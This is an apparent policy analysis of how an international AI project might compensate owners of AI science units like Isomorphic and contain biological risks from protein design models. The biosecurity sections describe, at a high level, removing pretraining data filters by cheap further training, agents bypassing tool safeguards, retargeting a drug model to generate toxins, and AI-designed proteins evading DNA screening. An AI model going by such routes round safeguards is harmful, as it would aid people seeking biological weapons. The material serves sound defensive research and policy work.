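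If a new law made a contract impossible to perform, English law would often let a partner recover money it had paid in advance, minus a fair amount for Isomorphic's expenses. Lilly and Novartis could then recover part of the $82.5 million they paid upfront, but nothing for the medicines they had hoped to sell. The contracts might give them better terms, but the published summaries do not cover who owns unfinished designs, whether a partner can leave after a change of owner, or which country's law applies. Governments could avoid this uncertainty by requiring the project to complete existing programmes.

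Isomorphic has not published the terms of its employees' shares or options. Staff who own shares would normally receive the same price as other holders of that class. Options not yet earned might become payable at once, turn into options in the project, or lapse. The project would have good reason to be generous, because scientists who lost their options could easily leave.

A low price could also hurt employees more than the newest investors, who may be paid first. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them choose between getting their money back first and taking their percentage of the proceeds. If the November investors have this right, a price of $50 billion would give them $5 billion either way. At $10 billion, they would take their $5 billion back, because their 10% would be worth only $1 billion. Everyone else, including staff, would share the remaining $5 billion.

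### What Isomorphic would cost

If the $50 billion valuation Dina cites includes the $5 billion that Isomorphic raised in November, that money bought 10% of the company. If Isomorphic also still has $7 billion of the $7.7 billion it has raised, a buyer paying $50 billion for the whole company would get that cash too, and so would in effect be paying $43 billion for the engine, drug programmes and staff. The cash will shrink because Isomorphic plans to spend the new money on its models, infrastructure and clinical development.

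A government would probably dispute the $50 billion. Headline valuations multiply the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, although older shares often have fewer rights. The finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) that this method overstated the value of large private companies by 48% on average. If Isomorphic's valuation were overstated by the same percentage, the company would be worth about $34 billion.

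The table shows how owners' compensation would depend on what the government took. The percentages in the last three rows are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Government action | Calculation | Government pays | Owners' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the whole company at the reported value | 100% of $50 billion | $50 billion, or $43 billion after cash | None |
| Buys the whole company at the lower estimate | $50 billion ÷ 1.48 | $34 billion, or $27 billion after cash | $16 billion, if the reported value was right |
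| Takes the models and leaves no copy | 50% of $43 billion | $21.5 billion | None, if 50% is right |
| Copies the models and leaves the originals | 5% of $43 billion | About $2.2 billion | None, if 5% is right |
| Takes nothing but limits training | Business loses 30% of its value | Probably nothing | $12.9 billion |

The third row would cause the most argument. Isomorphic's owners would say that their drug programmes were worth little without the engine, and that argument could push their claim towards $43 billion. The government would reply that a large biology model costs only millions of dollars to train. Neither figure measures the engine's market value well, because most of that value comes from years of experiments, confidential data and the drugs investors expect it to produce.

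Copying would be much cheaper because Isomorphic could continue its business. But the 5% figure is based on the project using its copy only for research. If the project designed competing drugs or licensed the models to Isomorphic's rivals, the owners could lose nearly as much as if they had lost the models altogether.

The last row shows why governments might prefer limits to a transfer. Owners could lose nearly $13 billion and have no good claim to compensation. The compute limits in the current drafts would probably cause a loss smaller than 30%, since AlphaFold 3 is far below all of them and Isomorphic could keep its existing models. Losing access to a general-purpose model might do more harm.

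Google DeepMind's science teams have no share price, so a valuer would have to estimate what a buyer would pay for their models, patents and contracts. If the project absorbed the whole laboratory, most of the payment would be for Gemini and a small part for the science teams.

It is also unclear who would pay. If Parliament nationalised Isomorphic, investors would bring their claims against Britain, although the whole project would benefit. Under Forethought's plan, Britain and the seven other non-US founders would together hold only 15% of the equity. Before passing the law, the British government should therefore insist that the project reimburse it.

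### Cash or a share of the project

The project could pay Isomorphic's owners in equity instead of cash. Forethought's plan leaves 23% of the project's equity for later members, including companies. If the project were worth $1 trillion, a $50 billion payment would take 5% of the equity. If it were worth less than about $217 billion, the same payment would exceed the 23%.

Equity would save the founders money at the start, when they also had to pay for chips and training runs, but it could cost them far more later. The former owners' 5% would be worth $500 billion if the $1 trillion project grew tenfold in value, but might be worth almost nothing if governments stopped the project because they could not make its models safe. Cash would give owners a fixed amount and leave this risk with governments.

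Owners have sometimes received securities instead of cash. Britain paid the aircraft and shipbuilding owners in tradable government bonds. In 1976 several bankrupt American railways, including Penn Central, had to transfer their lines to a new government-backed company, Conrail, in return for its securities. The Supreme Court had allowed this because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall, and Penn Central eventually settled for about $2.1 billion. Equity in an AI project would be harder to sell than a British bond, so owners would probably demand a similar right to claim any shortfall.

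Equity could also work against the project's purpose. Former owners would profit if the project released models quickly, and they could lobby governments for fast releases even without votes. State-linked investors are a further problem, because Forethought's plan gives votes only to countries. If Singapore joined the project, it might argue that the equity held by Temasek, its state-owned investment company, should count towards its national vote, and the draft has no rule for this.

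Cash plus later payments would suit Isomorphic better than either cash or equity alone, because nobody yet knows whether its drugs work. The project could pay part of the price immediately and more if a drug won approval. Drug companies already use such arrangements. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders another $9 a share if regulators approved three treatments by set dates. One approval came about five weeks late, so the shareholders received nothing extra. Isomorphic's owners would therefore want longer deadlines and a guarantee that the project would not delay trials or move the scientists to other work.

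## Which arrangement best contains biological risk?

Governments might accept the drawbacks of taking over a science unit if this kept dangerous biological knowledge away from people who would misuse it. The draft agreements offer little guidance on this because they mainly concern AI that escapes human control. A protein model poses almost no risk of that kind. The danger comes from its users, since the model does not plan and does nothing until someone gives it a task.

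### How a narrow model can be dangerous

To design a medicine, scientists need to know how molecules affect the body, and some of that knowledge could also help somebody design a poison. A model that predicts how a virus might mutate can help vaccine makers prepare, but it can also help identify the more dangerous variants. In 2022, researchers demonstrated this problem with a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. After they changed its goal, it generated tens of thousands of toxic candidates within hours, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, though the researchers did not make any of them.

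Few scientific models raise this concern. Google DeepMind's weather, fusion and mathematics models don't, and biological design tools vary widely. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 1,107 AI biology tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They rated 13 as a high concern and another 15 as needing case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 fell into neither group.

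The risk also depends on what other tools a user has. AI agents are general-purpose models that can plan and use software by themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could let people with little training use biological tools that once required an expert. Combining the two could also help experts design things they previously couldn't. An international project would control the strongest agents, but many of the biological tools would stay outside it.

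### How much AI adds to a malicious actor's abilities

Most controlled studies have tested general-purpose models, not biological design tools. Two studies from 2024, by OpenAI and RAND, found no statistically significant benefit over ordinary internet access. Later results are more mixed.

The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work. Participants with access to AI were not significantly more likely to complete the tasks than those without it, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. The models of December 2026 are much stronger, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result.

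AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On a test of specialised virology troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Neither result shows that someone could carry out a whole project in a laboratory. Critics of the laboratory trials argue that hands-on skill is a smaller barrier than biologists tend to assume.

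*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing design tools. Seven AI agents answered questions about which tool suited a given purpose. Many scored around 80%, but all did worse when the question described a realistic biological scenario. The agents could also operate two published tools, including ESM3, but most could not do so consistently. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help. The closed models, whose weights are private, often refused to continue, especially when a task involved viral proteins.

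Sceptics have good evidence too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and concluded that neither chatbots nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. The US National Academies found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) that newer models still struggle with viral mutations and with anything very different from their training data.

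Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. In the closest result, researchers used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable.

Together, these studies give more reason to worry about organised groups with some laboratory skill than about lone amateurs. Such groups could already carry out the physical work, so help with design would be more useful to them. But none of the studies measured what a biological design tool adds to a skilled and malicious group, partly because such an experiment could be dangerous or illegal. A project that controlled the strongest general-purpose models and filtered outsiders' requests would reduce the help available to amateurs, whatever happened to the science units.

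### Leaving sensitive data out of training

Developers who publish a model's weights can't control what people do with them, so some try to prevent the model from learning dangerous things. EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of ESM3. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

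*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers, including some from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, trained copies of ESM-2, an earlier protein model from Meta's former team, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They included viral proteins in the training data for some copies and left them out for others, then compared the models' predictions, including predictions of how mutations would change a protein.

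The filter worked moderately well. In the largest model, it lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed, which is encouraging for drug developers who don't work on viruses. However, most of the drop in correlation came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no drop.

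The protection was also cheap to remove. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, and the most expensive case cost $47 to $79 in chip time. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, more than 4,000 times the compute used in that case. Removing the protection gets more expensive as models grow, and it requires suitable data and some machine-learning skill. Maiwald and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show that anyone could use the restored model to make something harmful.

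Other tests support their conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that retraining Evo 2 on viruses excluded from its training data gave it a modest ability to recognise variants that evade immunity. ESM3 could still reconstruct some known hazardous proteins despite its filtered training data. A newer method, weight locking, alters a model's weights to make further training less effective, but informed attackers have partly overcome it. Filtering is worth doing because it costs little and hinders casual users, but it is a weak reason to consider an open model safe.

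### Controlling who can use a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can check its users, record their requests and withdraw access. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, its protein designer, to selected researchers. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes how it and Isomorphic give trusted partners access to models for work on vaccines and outbreak detection. Isomorphic has set up a unit that would use its design engine to help governments and non-profits respond to new outbreaks.

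NTI has proposed a more systematic version, summarised in *BioFirewall* (2026), in which access would depend on how risky the tool is and whether the user has a verified, legitimate purpose. Few developers do anything of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. Of the 13 tools that RAND and its partner rated as a high concern, 8 were fully open source.

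AI agents could weaken access controls further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they might bypass the safeguards built into individual tools, or rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. The Forum therefore recommends also placing safeguards on the agent and the surrounding software. These safeguards would work best with closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if equally capable open models answer the same requests.

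### Screening DNA orders

A biological design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes it. To do that, most laboratories would order synthetic DNA from a supplier, which can check the order against sequences from known pathogens and toxins. This check works whether the design came from Isomorphic, a free model or a person using a textbook.

Screening has weaknesses, but suppliers can fix some of them. Researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that existing screening software did not reliably recognise. They told the industry before publishing, and worked with four DNA suppliers on software updates that improved detection. Google DeepMind is trying to adapt its watermarking technology so that suppliers could recognise AI-generated sequences. Chan and colleagues caution that researchers have so far tested biological watermarks only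 on computers, and don't know whether the marked molecules would still work.

American rules are becoming stricter. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
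- Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years.
- Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

A researcher who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, so it might not apply to Isomorphic's own experiments or to those of its drug partners. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American requirements could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to the United States.

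An international project would not automatically have to follow national rules on DNA screening. If it absorbed a biology unit and built its own laboratories, its founders would need to write screening into the treaty or agree to follow a member country's rules.

### The American threshold for biological models

For a little over a year, the United States had a compute threshold specifically for biology. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the weights, and their safety test results, but they did not need permission to train.

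President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal threshold for biological models appears to have replaced it. Current American rules on biological risk mostly cover laboratory work: the new DNA screening policy, and a July 2026 policy that bars federal funding for certain experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. The European Union requires testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that works only with proteins would normally fall outside those rules.

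The 2023 threshold would have covered ESM3, Evo 2 and ESMC, the protein language model on which Biohub built its structure predictor, ESMFold2. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, which reproduces Biohub's description of the model, gives the model's training compute as 2.37×10²³ FLOP. AlphaFold 3's training compute was less than half the threshold, so it would not have been covered.

Compute is a poor guide to biological danger, however. The largest model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6×10²¹ FLOP, estimated in the same way as the figure for Evo 2. When its training data included viruses, it could predict some effects of viral mutations. Its training compute was far below the 2023 threshold, and even the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would let anyone train it without a report. Forethought would let only the project do large training runs aimed at engineered pathogens, but every existing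 biology model used far too little compute to count as a large run. Regulators would do better to test what a model can predict or design, and to use compute only to decide which developers must report.

### ESMFold2 is open and IsoDDE is closed

A unit's owner is a poor guide to how open its models will be, as two protein models from 2026 show. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE to itself since announcing it in February. In May, Biohub released ESMFold2 with its code and weights. Anyone can use it commercially, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*.

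According to the model description that Biohub published with the weights, a safety team assessed the risks before the release, and Biohub drew on this assessment in deciding to publish. Biohub's online service has guardrails, but a user who downloads the weights can avoid them.

Isomorphic's secrecy probably has more to do with business than biosecurity. It still makes misuse harder, but that protection would last only as long as the business reason did. A future owner could sell access widely, or publish an old version of the engine after building a better one.

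Companies as well as non-profits publish models, though they may withhold some. EvolutionaryScale was a company when it released a small version of ESM3 and kept the largest one for paying customers. Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, gave academics the weights of AlphaFold 3 but kept those of AlphaProteo.

### How much is left to contain

The case against elaborate controls is that open models have already spread most of the relevant abilities. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of ESMFold2 or Boltz-2. General-purpose models can now design working proteins too. Anthropic's Claude has done so autonomously, according to Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has done so with some help from specialised models. Restricting specialised tools would therefore block only one of several routes to these abilities. Open tools also help defenders, including vaccine researchers who couldn't afford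 a contract with Isomorphic.

The counterargument is that the best models and much of the laboratory data remain private. In Isomorphic's own tests, IsoDDE predicts how strongly a drug will bind more accurately than Boltz-2 does. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told Scientific American he was especially impressed by its predictions for molecules very different from those in its training data. NTI's experts consider this kind of generalisation a persistent weakness of biological models, so a closed model that had overcome it would be worth guarding.

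The lead in software may not last long. ESMFold2 appeared about three and a half months after IsoDDE. The computational biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov found ESMFold2's predictions of how proteins interact impressive but not very surprising, since Isomorphic and several open projects had already made similar progress. Outsiders can't run IsoDDE, so they can't tell how much of the gap has closed.

Private data could matter for longer, because a competitor would have to repeat the experiments. But most of Isomorphic's data presumably concerns potential drugs for cancer and immune disease, and would be of limited use to someone designing a pathogen. Measurements of how mutations affect dangerous viruses are a greater concern, but many of those come from university and government laboratories, so taking over Isomorphic would not protect that data.

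Some researchers therefore propose restricting the most sensitive data. Chan and colleagues describe a scheme that would control each biological dataset according to how much it could help somebody misuse AI. A RAND report from August 2026 also recommends protecting sensitive biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Restricting new data would also make filtering more durable, because an attacker needs training data to restore an ability. However, it wouldn't contain the many viral sequences that are already public.

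The argument about open alternatives is strongest for ordinary structure prediction, where free models are good and the medical benefits are large, and much weaker for models trained on unpublished measurements of pathogens. Any arrangement for the science units should treat these two kinds of model differently, even if the same team built both.

### Absorption, spin-off and exemption compared

The comparison below assumes that the project has strong security and that a spin-off has no special conditions attached to its sale.

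| | Absorption | Spin-off | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Probably the strongest, but one breach could expose many models | Depends on the buyer; a small company can afford less protection | The parent's existing security |
| Openness | Governments decide; risky models would probably stay closed | Anything from Biohub's free release to a private investor's secrecy | The owner decides, within any conditions of the exemption |
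| Oversight | The project supervises its own scientists unless the treaty adds outside inspectors | Ordinary national law | A regulator could set conditions and withdraw permission |
| Concentration of dangerous knowledge | Highest | Lowest, with more places to protect | Low; units stay apart from the project's best model |

Absorption looks best if the main danger is theft by outsiders. A facility built to protect a superintelligent AI from foreign spies could easily protect a protein model too. It would do little to reduce the risk from models that are already public or from people who are allowed inside.

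Even a laboratory with excellent physical security depends on the people who have access to it, and insiders have caused serious harm before. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

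Governments are another risk. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. The convention still has no verification system. An international project might be safer than a national one, because scientists from nine countries would find it hard to hide such work from each other. But strict secrecy inside the facility would reduce that advantage, since few people would see what other teams were doing. The founders could let outside inspectors examine the project's biology work, but those inspectors would need the right to see everything.

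Absorption would also combine the two things that the Frontier Model Forum worries about together. If the project's biologists had unfiltered use of its general-purpose model, the project would have more biological capability in one place than any company or government has today. An exempt unit with filtered access would be less productive, but a single dishonest employee there could do less damage.

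A spin-off spreads knowledge most widely. This reduces the harm from any one breach, but gives thieves more places to try and leaves more organisations to supervise. Accidents may matter too. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that AI is bringing more people into advanced biological work, including some with little experience of laboratory safety. A new owner that set up its own laboratory would need to gain that experience, while one that sent designs to Merck or Johnson & Johnson could rely on theirs.

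A government could attach safety conditions to the sale, but it would have to make them bind later buyers. Meta's former protein team had three employers in just over two years, and each could have taken a different view of what to publish.

An exemption is the most practical way to supervise a unit over time, because the regulator can withdraw it. The drafts don't yet use this power for biology. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty would exempt an activity only if the agency's director-general considered it safe. But the treaty's purpose is to prevent superintelligence, so a protein model could easily pass that test and still be useful to a poisoner. The agency would need biologists on its staff and separate exemption conditions for biology.

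For a unit that handles high-risk models, those conditions could include:

- testing by outside experts before each major release;
- no publication of weights for models that fail those tests;
- identity checks and records for outside users;
- DNA orders only from suppliers that screen every customer.

Most units could meet these conditions with little difficulty. Isomorphic already keeps its weights private, and a weather team wouldn't need to meet any of the conditions. Biohub might have to keep some future models closed, which would be a loss for the scientists who rely on its free tools. Biohub isn't part of an AI lab, so the conditions would cover it only if they applied to every developer of high-risk biological models.

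A few assets, such as models trained on secret measurements of dangerous pathogens, might still belong inside a secure government facility. Isomorphic's outbreak unit could eventually hold some of these if it worked closely with governments on vaccines. The project or a national biodefence laboratory could store them and let approved Isomorphic scientists use them there, while the rest of the company continued to design cancer drugs in its own offices.
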